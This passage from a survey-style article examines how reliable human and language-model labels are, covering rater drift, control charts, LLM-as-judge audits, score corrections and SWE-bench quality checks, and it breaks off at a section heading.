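Sorting news articles by topic is easier to repeat than judging preferences. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person relabelled a set of articles and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 with their own earlier labels. The 68% agreement for preferences would be a kappa of only 0.36 if raters chose each side equally often. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reached 0.93 on the news articles, but a model that repeats its mistakes also scores highly on this test.

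Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, asked two researchers whether uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers annoyed them. Each researcher saw 80 items a second time without being told. One repeated their first label on 76% of these items and the other on 84%. The two researchers agreed with each other on 74% of items, but their kappa was only 0.18, because both found most uses acceptable.

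The choice of measure can make raters look more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. This is a good result, but the test is lenient, because two random ratings on this scale fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

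A rater can also repeat one part of a judgement and change another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, they put the boundaries in much the same places but gave many segments different labels. Because the study had only one expert, it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

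In PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, some people contradicted themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of near-duplicate records, each pair from the same person. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of these, 44 were exact repeats, whose scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?"

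The researchers selected those 44 cases because the scores differed, and they don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves. The 20% figure is closer to a base rate, but it covers similar items, not identical ones. They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. That is compatible with 20% overall only if a few people with many consistent pairs supplied most of the data, or if the median left out people with no inconsistencies.

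Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases gave the rater no plausible basis for a preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, reasonable considerations favored different answers. For example, the neutral answer about Kanye could seem balanced or evasive, and a rater might see it differently each time.

### Fatigue within a session

CIFAR-10H, the set of small images that many people labelled, also records the order in which each worker saw them. Each of the 2,571 workers labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images and the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks.

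If every worker had been right 95% of the time throughout, chance would have produced only about one drop of this size. At least some of the 18 drops are therefore probably real, although they affected fewer than 1% of workers. Harder images can't explain them, because the other workers stayed accurate on the same images. Tiredness could have caused the drops, but so could boredom or a phone call.

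One worker passed nine of the ten checks but fell to about 15% accuracy for around 20 images before recovering. With one check for every 20 images on average, a lapse of that length will usually include only one or two checks. Catching such lapses requires looking at accuracy by position in the session as well as the total number of checks passed.

Longer and more demanding work may tire people more. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They also cite an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The drafts generally became less similar to the final versions as the day went on, though the similarity partly recovered around lunchtime.

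There is no standard estimate of how much fatigue affects labelling. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulated tired raters but found no measured figure in the literature it reviewed, so it assumed one. In one of its examples, a rater's performance drops by 2% each time they pass a workload threshold.

### Changes over weeks and months

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three South African students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana over about two months. Their agreement fell from about 94% in the first main batch to 68% in the seventh (a drop in kappa from 0.92 to 0.60). Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale but doesn't show the decline.

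The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but most of the speedup came before agreement fell. Two of them also began to give the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. If the final labels were in random order, runs would average about 1.6, so a different mix of tweets could explain some of the change.

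Agreement was much higher when the students labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. However, the early batches had both short gaps and fresh raters, while the last batch had an average gap of over 20 days and was labelled during coursework and exam preparation. Abdulmumin and colleagues did not let the students see each other's labels, but three people who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together and talking. Having the students relabel some early tweets at the end would have shown whether any of them had changed their standard.

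Practice can also make raters more sensitive. One of the two researchers in the "rather than" study said this had happened to them. That researcher found 11.5% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set. The other researcher's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The later set contained different passages, so these changes are only weak evidence that the researchers' standards shifted. If both did shift, they moved in opposite directions, and averaging the two rates would mostly hide the changes.

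Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. For example, people who spend weeks reading distressing material might start to favour responses that offer immediate and intense emotional validation. Suppose 70% of labels favour response A under ordinary conditions and 50% do so under strain. If strained raters produce 30% of the labels, the share favouring A will be:

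0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.64

Collecting more labels under the same conditions would give a more precise estimate of 64%, not bring it closer to 70%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five testable predictions and set out an audit and a pilot study, but they have not tested the idea. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is less direct evidence about people who compare responses.

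A project can change how raters judge an item by changing the other items they see or the format of the question. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Levari and colleagues, which found that how readily people apply a category depends on how common it is in what they are shown. If a safety team's models improve and raters see fewer dangerous responses, the raters may start to call milder ones dangerous. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores and direct choices for 500 pairs of responses. The scores and the direct choice disagreed for 58% of the pairs, counting pairs that were tied in only one format.

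### Hidden repeats and recurring items

To measure stability, a project can draw a random sample of each rater's earlier items, give them new identifiers and mix them in with new work. It should hide the earlier answer, reverse the order of the responses and wait long enough for the rater to forget the item.

The direction of the changes helps to separate drift from inconsistency. Suppose a rater repeats 200 comparisons between a long and a short response, and changes 64 answers. If 32 changes go each way, the rater is inconsistent but has the same standard as before. If 44 go from long to short and 20 from short to long, the net movement is 24 towards short responses. Without drift, a change would be equally likely in either direction and the net movement would have a standard deviation of √64 = 8, so a net movement of 24 is unlikely to be chance.

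A few repeated items say little about how consistent a rater is. In a later part of the "rather than" study, one researcher gave the same label to all ten hidden repeats, but someone who repeats their own label only 74% of the time would still match all ten in about 5% of such tests. The timing of the repeats also matters. In the main set, the 80 repeats came from earlier in the same batch, so they could not detect a change between batches.

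Checking each rater's repeats every week is expensive, so a project can also give the whole group a fixed set of *recurring items*, as OpenAI did with its supervised baseline and the Reddit users' summaries. The team doesn't need to know the right answer to these items, only how often raters usually give each judgment, but it has to replace them gradually, as with control questions.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

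A *control chart* plots the rate for each week against limits that chance should rarely cross. Suppose raters normally prefer the longer response on 70% of the recurring items, and the group judges 200 of these a week. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

The traditional limits are three standard deviations (three sigma) either way, or about 60% and 80%. If the true rate falls to 65%, the weekly figure will drop below the lower limit only about 8% of the time, so the team would take about 13 weeks on average to notice.

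More items or narrower limits would help:

| Items each week | Limits around 70% | False alarms | Chance of catching a fall to 65% in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.7 points (3 sigma) | 1 in 370 weeks | 8% |
| 200 | ±6.4 points (1.96 sigma) | 1 in 20 weeks | 35% |
| 680 | ±5.3 points (3 sigma) | 1 in 370 weeks | 44% |
| 680 | ±3.4 points (1.96 sigma) | 1 in 20 weeks | 80% |
| 1,260 | ±3.9 points (3 sigma) | 1 in 370 weeks | 80% |

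Detecting a five-point fall with 80% power takes about 680 items at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly twice as many with three-sigma limits.

These figures treat each week's items as a new random sample. Using the same items every week removes the variation between items, so the weekly rate varies a little less. If raters repeat their choices 68% of the time, as in the three-day study, the three-sigma limits for 200 items narrow to about ±8.5 points. A five-point fall would still go undetected in about nine weeks out of ten.

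A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is better at finding small changes that last, because it adds up evidence from several weeks. To watch for a fall from 70% to 65%, the team updates a running total each week:

new total = old total + (70 − this week's rate) − 2.5

If the result is negative, the total returns to zero. The 2.5 is half the change the team wants to detect, and it stops small chance shortfalls from building up. Setting the alarm at 11 makes false alarms about as rare as they are with three-sigma limits.

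| Week | Rate | Shortfall minus 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 64% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 63% | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 65% | 2.5 | 12.5 |

None of these weekly results would cross the three-sigma limit, but the running total triggers an alarm in week 5, which is about the average time it takes to detect a fall of this size. A second running total can detect rises.

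Hospitals use a version of this chart that adjusts for how ill their patients are. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using the same kind of chart to track how often clinicians disagree with a language model that judges clinical AI. An alarm would lead to a review of the AI system, the judge, the rubric and the mix of cases, since any of them could have changed.

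### What to do after an alarm

The team first needs to know whether the raters or the items changed. If the alarm came from ordinary batches, the team can take 500 comparisons from before the change and 500 from after it, mix them, and have one group of raters label them all. If the new labels favour long responses equally often in both sets, the original raters probably changed. If the new labels reproduce the old difference, the responses probably changed, and the original labels may be fine.

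When a standard has moved by mistake, the team can relabel everything since the last good check. If it uses a cumulative sum, it can reasonably start from the last week the total was zero. Relabelling everything can be expensive. If the project collects 10,000 labels a week and the alarm comes after five weeks, 50,000 labels are suspect, but a shift of five percentage points means a net change of only about 2,500 labels. Raters who repeat their choices 68% of the time would change about 16,000 of the 50,000 labels even if nobody's standard had moved. Most of the changes would replace one chance answer with another, so it makes sense to relabel only the kinds of item that the drift affected.

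Another option is to keep the labels and include the rating period in the statistical model. For scores out of five, this can be a simple correction. If the same items averaged 3.6 in March and 3.4 in June, the team can add 0.2 to the June scores, provided scores fell by the same amount across the whole scale.

Comparisons need a different correction, because a general increase in strictness affects both responses and cancels out. The model has to include the quality that raters now treat differently. If that is length, the probability of preferring A becomes:

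1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + b × (length of A − length of B)))

b has a separate value for each period, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards as before. The team fixes b at zero for the period whose standard it wants to keep, and the model estimates b for the other periods. This works only if the team has identified the right quality and the comparisons are similar enough across periods to distinguish a change in taste from a change in the responses.

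Sometimes the team wants the new standard, as when the InstructGPT researchers replaced their question about potential harm. In that case, the old labels were correct under the old standard. If the team numbers each version of the guidelines and stores that number with every label, it can relabel only the categories whose rules changed. The team should also store the date, an anonymous rater identifier and the item's position in the session.

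Shorter sessions might prevent fatigue, but relabelling and new guidelines won't. Showing items in random order at least stops tired judgements from falling mainly on one model or topic. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks each expert's recent accuracy and sends an expert fewer cases when their accuracy drops. It outperformed systems that ignored changes over time, but the experts in the tests were simulated. When raters are randomly inconsistent, collecting more votes or adding a "tie" option will help more than retraining them.

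### When drift looks like progress

Suppose a developer's old model beat a fixed competitor in 60% of comparisons in January, and its new model beats the same competitor in 68% in June. The eight-point improvement may be partly due to a change in the raters. To find out, the developer can have the June raters judge the old model's responses again:

| | January raters | June raters |
|---|---|---|
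| Old model | 60% | 65% |
| New model | – | 68% |

The old model gained five points without changing, so only three of the eight points can be attributed to the new one. Even those three are uncertain, because with 500 comparisons per model in June, the 95% margin on the difference is about six points either way.

Drift can also hide progress. If raters get used to better responses and become stricter, a new model may get the same average score as the old one did, even though people would prefer the new model's responses in a side-by-side comparison.

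In the "rather than" study, one researcher judged uses of the phrase in papers written by GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model. The researcher found 12% of the uses annoying in one session and 20% in a later one. If a different model had written the later papers, that model would have seemed to write worse. The samples contained only 67 and 100 uses, so the difference could be chance, but Zamaraeva and colleagues advise comparing models only within the same session.

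Changing the format between evaluations can have a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues tested a system that generated several answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. When people chose between responses, its win rate was 11.2 points higher than the basic model's. When they scored responses separately, the lead was only 4 points. A developer that switched from scores to choices between releases could report a gain of about seven points with the same system.

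The safest way to compare an old model with a new one is to have the same raters judge both models' responses to the same prompts in one randomly ordered batch, with the same instructions and without knowing which model wrote each response. Developers therefore need to keep the old model's responses or be able to generate them again. Showing the two responses side by side also cancels out any general change in how strict raters are, but not a change in what they prefer. If raters have come to prefer longer responses since January and the new model writes longer ones, it will win more often in June than it would have in January.

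## Language models as judges, with people auditing them

A company whose chatbots hold thousands of conversations a day can't have people label them all. It can use a *judge*, a language model that scores the output of other AI systems, and have people check a sample of the scores. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a system at Meta, used to judge business agents, which are chatbots that answer customers on behalf of individual merchants.

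The right answer depends on the merchant, since a promise of delivery in three days may be true for one shop and false for another. The operator also needs to know why a conversation failed. If the model didn't follow the merchant's delivery policy, the operator can improve the model, but if the merchant never supplied a policy, the operator can only ask for one.

The judge therefore consists of many small judges, each answering one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the merchant's procedure. Fixed rules combine the answers into one of seven outcomes for the whole conversation. Three of these outcomes are failures, caused by a *model-capability gap*, a *knowledge-coverage gap* (the merchant's information was missing) or both.

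### Tracing each dispute to its cause

The language model judge labels the conversations, and a rater labels a sample of them without seeing the judge's labels. If the two labels match, that label is final. If they differ, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Top raters audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them on a smaller set.

If the judge and the rater are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they will agree on 68% of two-way labels, and the other 32% will go to a reviewer. Both will be wrong on 4% of items, which is about 6% of the items they agree on. They will both be wrong more often if they have the same misconception, which is quite possible because they follow the same guidelines. A reviewer who sees only disagreements will never find these errors.

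Suppose a merchant wants its agent to ask for an order number before an email address, but the agent asks for the email address first. If the rater overlooked this, the team corrects the label and can retrain the rater. If the judge missed it, the developers improve the judge. If the guidelines don't explain whether the order matters, the team rewrites them and must also release a new version of the judge, because the judge's prompts implement the same guidelines.

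### Reference labels that change and some that don't

Settled disputes become new reference labels. The team tests raters on these labels every two weeks and uses the results to assign work. It also hides some of the labeled items in the normal queue as control questions. The reference set has tiers, and experts review a smaller part of it.

New versions of the judge are tested on a separate, fixed set of items that experts have checked. If the items changed with every version, a better score might only mean that they had become easier. But products and customers change while the fixed set doesn't, so audits of live traffic are still needed even when the judge scores well. If most items in the renewed set come from disputes, they will be harder than ordinary conversations, and a rater's score on them will understate the rater's accuracy on normal work.

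### Net detection rate and the size of the audit

Luo and Gao evaluate the whole system by its *net detection rate*, which statisticians call Youden's J. For failures, this is the share of real problems the judge finds minus the share of sound conversations it wrongly flags. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. If a tenth of conversations have a problem, a judge that never reports one matches a perfect reviewer 90% of the time, but its net detection rate is 0.

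The rate also determines how much of a real change the judge can show. If it finds 75% of problems and wrongly flags 20% of sound conversations, its net detection rate is 0.55, and:

measured share of problems = 0.20 + 0.55 × true share

When the true share falls from 20% to 10%, the measured share falls only from 31% to 25.5%.

The team decides how many conversations to audit based on how precisely it needs to know these error rates, not on how much budget is left over. If it audits 1,000 random conversations and 100 of them have a problem, a net detection rate of 0.55 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 100 problem conversations. Halving the margin would require auditing about 4,000 random conversations.

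Agreement between raters is a poor measure of label quality, because it can fall while the labels get better. Raters who almost always answer "no problem" agree with each other, and they agree less once some of them begin to notice real problems.

### What the audits found

The judge was good enough to help raters and had been in production for over a year before anyone measured its net detection rate against audited labels.

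| Audit | Model-capability gaps | Knowledge-coverage gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At first, the judge detected model-capability gaps no better than chance, although the measures of its separate parts had all looked acceptable. This may be because the judge consists of several smaller judges and reports a gap if any one of them finds a fault, so their false alarms add up. If ten smaller judges each independently flag 5% of sound conversations by mistake, together they will flag about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

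The last row is harder to interpret. Luo and Gao call it the "human co-pilot", but elsewhere they use "co-pilot" for people and the judge working together, so the row may not describe people working alone. They also give no margins of error.

In a continuous record for one agent in one locale, the judge improved on four measures by 0.17 to 0.55 over four and a half months. The raters also improved, by 0.11 to 0.16. The guidelines, the judge, the raters' training and the audit samples all changed during this period, so nobody can tell which change helped. At the end, the judge was still 0.29 behind the raters on knowledge-coverage gaps, but it was 0.13 ahead in the last audit in the table, so which of them is better seems to depend on the sample.

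The results barely changed over the next ten weeks. The judge lost 0.07 on knowledge-coverage gaps, about two-fifths of its earlier gain. Then the raters' labels began to match the audited ones in every case. Luo and Gao take this to mean that the audit could no longer measure the raters, not that the raters were perfect. That seems right, since auditors who had begun to confirm whatever label they saw would produce the same result.

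They also compared three ways of deciding whether the agent had completed the customer's task. *Precision* is the share of conversations marked "completed" that really were, and *recall* is the share of completed conversations that were marked "completed". The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Agent | Labels from | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
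| A | Judge | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
| A | People | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
| A | Both | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| B | Judge | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| B | People | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 0.36 |
| B | Both | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

The combination did best for both agents, but the samples may have been small. The figures for agent A are consistent with a sample of 78 conversations, 26 of them completed. If that was the sample size, the combination labeled only five more conversations correctly than the judge alone. Marking every conversation "not completed" would have been correct 67% of the time, almost as often as people were.

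The regular tests led the team to move reviewers to different work more than 70 times. The team also investigated when a measure fell below its limit. Afterwards, recall for failures rose from 0.58 to 0.80 on one product, and recall for knowledge gaps from 0.24 to 0.81 on another. Some of this recovery might have happened anyway, because investigations start when a figure is unusually low, and such figures tend to be followed by higher ones.

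### Correcting many model scores with a few human labels

A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the overall score without changing any individual label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. The formula requires the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of incorrect answers it rejects.

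Suppose a judge marks 60% of 10,000 answers as correct. People check a random 200 of them and find that 100 are correct and 100 are not. The judge had accepted 90 of the correct answers and rejected 70 of the incorrect ones. A model that got everything wrong would therefore still score 30% with this judge, and one that got everything right would score 90%. A score of 60% is halfway between the two, so the corrected accuracy is 50%:

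(score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50

The interval has to include the uncertainty in all three inputs. The variance is approximately:

[0.60 × 0.40 / 10,000 + 0.50² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.50² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100] / 0.60² = 0.00215

The two 0.50² terms are the squared shares of incorrect and correct answers, and 0.60 in the denominator is the judge's net detection rate. The square root is 0.046, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.046, or about nine percentage points. Lee and colleagues also correct for limited samples, which makes almost no difference here.

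| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 60% | 59–61% |
| Judge's score, corrected | 50% | 41–59% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 50% | 43–57% |
| Human labels, adjusted with the judge's scores | 50% | 44–56% |

The uncorrected score looks precise but is ten points too high. The correction removes the bias, but with a judge this weak, the corrected score is less precise than one based on the human labels alone. If the judge were right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, the corrected score's margin of error would be about 3.5 points, half that of the human labels.

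The last row uses PPI++, a method that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with the older formula:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on everything − judge's score on the sample)

The method sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise, which here is about 0.6. If the sample happened to contain easier answers than average, so that the judge accepted 64% of the sample but only 60% of all answers, the estimate would fall by about 2.5 points.

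The older formula has the advantage of working even when the audited answers contain a different share of correct answers than the full set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A team can therefore check extra wrong answers on purpose, or reuse an old audit.

Reusing an audit of the judge is risky when the answers come from a different model. Suppose model A is right 55% of the time and model B 50%. The judge rejects 70% of wrong answers from either model, but it accepts 90% of B's correct answers and only 70% of A's, perhaps because A's explanations are in an unfamiliar style. A's uncorrected score will be 52% and B's 60%. If the team corrects both scores with the error rates it measured on B, A's estimate becomes (0.52 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 37%, and B's becomes 50%, so A appears 13 points worse than B when it is actually 5 points better.

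Fiedler found such a reversal with real answers to biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. One judge had a net detection rate of 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler recommends measuring the rate separately for each model and reporting the difference before trusting any comparison. For the same reason, Luo and Gao want the judge's rates measured again whenever the product, traffic, guidelines or judge changes.

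All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the auditors make the same mistake, the correction applies it to all 10,000 answers.

### Sending people the doubtful labels

A corrected total is enough for a test score, but training requires the individual labels to be right. Checking labels at random finds few errors for the effort. RLTHF, the method Xu and colleagues were testing when they relabelled HH-RLHF, sends people the comparisons that a model has probably mislabelled.

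GPT-4o first labels every comparison, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. For each comparison, they subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. A gap of +3 means that the label fits the general pattern, and a gap of −3 means that it strongly conflicts with it. After sorting the comparisons by gap, the software uses sharp bends in the resulting curve to divide them:

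| Gap | What happens to GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|
| Large and positive | The method keeps it |
| In between | The method leaves some out of the next round of training |
| Low or slightly negative | A person labels the comparison, as far as the budget allows |
| Strongly negative | The method reverses it without asking anyone |

The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels they trusted, with each human label repeated four times, and went through the process again. They got the best results by doing this on a quarter of the data and letting the final reward model label the rest.

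People labelled 6% of HH-RLHF (about 9,700 comparisons) and 7% of OpenAI's summarisation data (about 6,500). The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. Each of these labels raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a human label on a randomly chosen comparison for HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much for the summaries.

Choosing the right comparisons was only part of the reason. In a test with a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repeated human labels and the exclusion of doubtful ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%. The random baseline seems to have had neither feature, so it may understate how well labeling randomly chosen comparisons could work.

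A project with ordinary, inconsistent raters would probably need more human labels than the 6% figure suggests, or end with lower accuracy. The experiment collected no new labels and used the datasets' existing ones as its "human" answers, including those that a reward model had flipped. The flipped labels are easier for another reward model to predict than the originals were.

### Why some checks have to be random

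RLTHF can miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o usually labels the longer response as better, the reward model learns to score longer responses higher. The wrong labels then have large positive reward gaps, so RLTHF keeps them and trains on them again.

Xu and colleagues have people check some of the confident labels to find out whether GPT-4o has broadly misunderstood the task. They check less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 comparisons in HH-RLHF. If the confident group had 80,000 labels and 3% of them were wrong, the check would find about five of the 2,400 mistakes, and 97% agreement would look like a success.

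Using a second model to pick out doubtful labels helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Models that often disagree, as they did in the HH-RLHF audit, may still make some of the same mistakes.

Targeted checks also can't show how many errors there are overall. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 labels, and 30% of those are wrong, compared with 4% of the rest. Reviewing only the flagged labels finds 300 errors and misses 360. A random sample of 200 unflagged labels would contain about eight errors, from which the team can estimate the total:

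0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 4% = 6.6%, with a 95% margin of about 2.4 points

If the eight errors have something in common, such as labels that favor long responses, the team can search for more like them. The random share can be small, but the team must choose it without using the model being checked.

### When people see the model's answer first

Luo and Gao hide the judge's answer from the rater who labels first, but an earlier project at OpenAI showed it to reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write criticisms of other models' answers. Contractors hid bugs in code, then rated the criticisms partly on whether they identified the bugs.

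The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of cases, the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other raters re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing a criticism, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

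The difference could have arisen because CriticGPT picked out worse answers or because its criticism persuaded reviewers, rightly or wrongly. Giving other reviewers the same answers without the criticisms would have separated these explanations. The reviewers evidently didn't accept everything, since about three-quarters of the reported problems made no such difference to the rating. In the coding tests, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and their finished reviews had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. However, McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the corrected labels, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases.

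Later evidence suggests that people can be much less selective. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In its main part, workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust or the wish to get back to normal. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4 and others did not.

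| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's score against the workers' labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover three ways of showing workers the suggestions, including one that disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were not faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

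F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 because the workers' labels had moved towards its answers, which had not changed. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, gained as much when workers saw its suggestions instead. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Workers labelled four excerpts as showing that people based vaccine decisions on data when they had no suggestions, and 19 when they saw text suggestions from GPT-4.

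The experiment shows that five matching labels aren't five independent judgements if everyone saw the same suggestion. It doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, because the task has no agreed answers and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that workers had overlooked. Experts may be more selective. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts adopted the information a model had extracted 60% of the time, and the work took 25% less time.

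The same question arises with a tool that Uber's data-labelling business built to catch mistakes before raters submit their work. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model breaks a client's instructions into single rules. For people who write practice conversations, a rule might set the length of a message or require a greeting or a professional tone. Ordinary code checks the format, a small model checks simple rules and a larger one checks subjective rules. The rater sees any warnings after about two seconds and can dismiss them.

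During a month in production, raters accepted 82% of the flagged errors and fixed them. Malreddy and colleagues count the other 18% as false alarms. But that assumes that raters were right every time they accepted or dismissed a warning, and the tool's own benchmark gives reason to doubt it:

| Kind of rule | Share of warnings that were right | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 100% | 100% |
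| Simple | 91% | 82% |
| Subjective | 40% | 88% |

Overall, only 62–67% of warnings in the benchmark were right. If production warnings were right 64% of the time, 36 in every 100 would be false alarms. Raters dismissed only 18 in every 100, so they would have changed at least 18 things that weren't wrong. Production warnings may have been more reliable, because each benchmark conversation contained only one planted error and actual work may contain more. Malreddy and colleagues also acknowledge that practice, easier projects and changes to the interface may have affected the acceptance rate.

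Acceptance shows that raters found a warning plausible, or easier to follow than to dispute. Uber could test whether the tool improves the work by showing warnings to a random half of its raters and having reviewers assess everyone's finished work without knowing who saw the warnings. The reviewers would also find errors the tool missed, which the 82% does not count. A few deliberately false warnings would show how often raters follow the tool when it is wrong.

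## Coding and mathematics benchmarks: checked labels that failed a second check

In coding and mathematics benchmarks, the reference label is a set of tests or a stored answer. A computer can run a program against the tests or compare a number with the stored answer, but people still decide which programs and numbers count as right. In 2026, second checks found many errors in three well-known benchmarks.

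### How OpenAI screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench consists of problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests that check it. The project's developers wrote those tests to go with their own fix.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows how this can be unfair. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a setting called "copy" has no effect. To pass, a model must add a warning that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the project's developers chose in a discussion the model can't see.

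OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen problems. To qualify, they had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the description was too vague, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant a severe fault. OpenAI kept the highest of the three ratings, so a single developer could remove a problem. (Acceptance sampling would instead have accepted or rejected the whole batch.)

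At least one developer found a severe fault in the description of 38.3% of problems and in the tests of 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems for these or other major faults. It drew the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from the rest, keeping as many of the hardest as it could and choosing the others at random. The best score of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

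OpenAI expected its rule to remove many sound problems. Suppose each developer notices 60% of the faulty problems, wrongly objects to 15% of the sound ones, and errs independently of the others:

| Objections needed | Faulty problems removed | Sound problems removed |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 94% | 39% |
| Two of three | 65% | 6% |

Even the stricter rule leaves many faulty problems when the original set is poor. If 55% of the problems were faulty at the start, the rule would remove 69% of all problems, close to OpenAI's figure, but 11% of those left would still be faulty. If each developer noticed only half of the faulty problems, 20% of those left would be faulty.

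Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed. It pointed out that the projects' maintainers had vetted every fix and that three reviewers had then checked every problem.

### The audit of 138 problems

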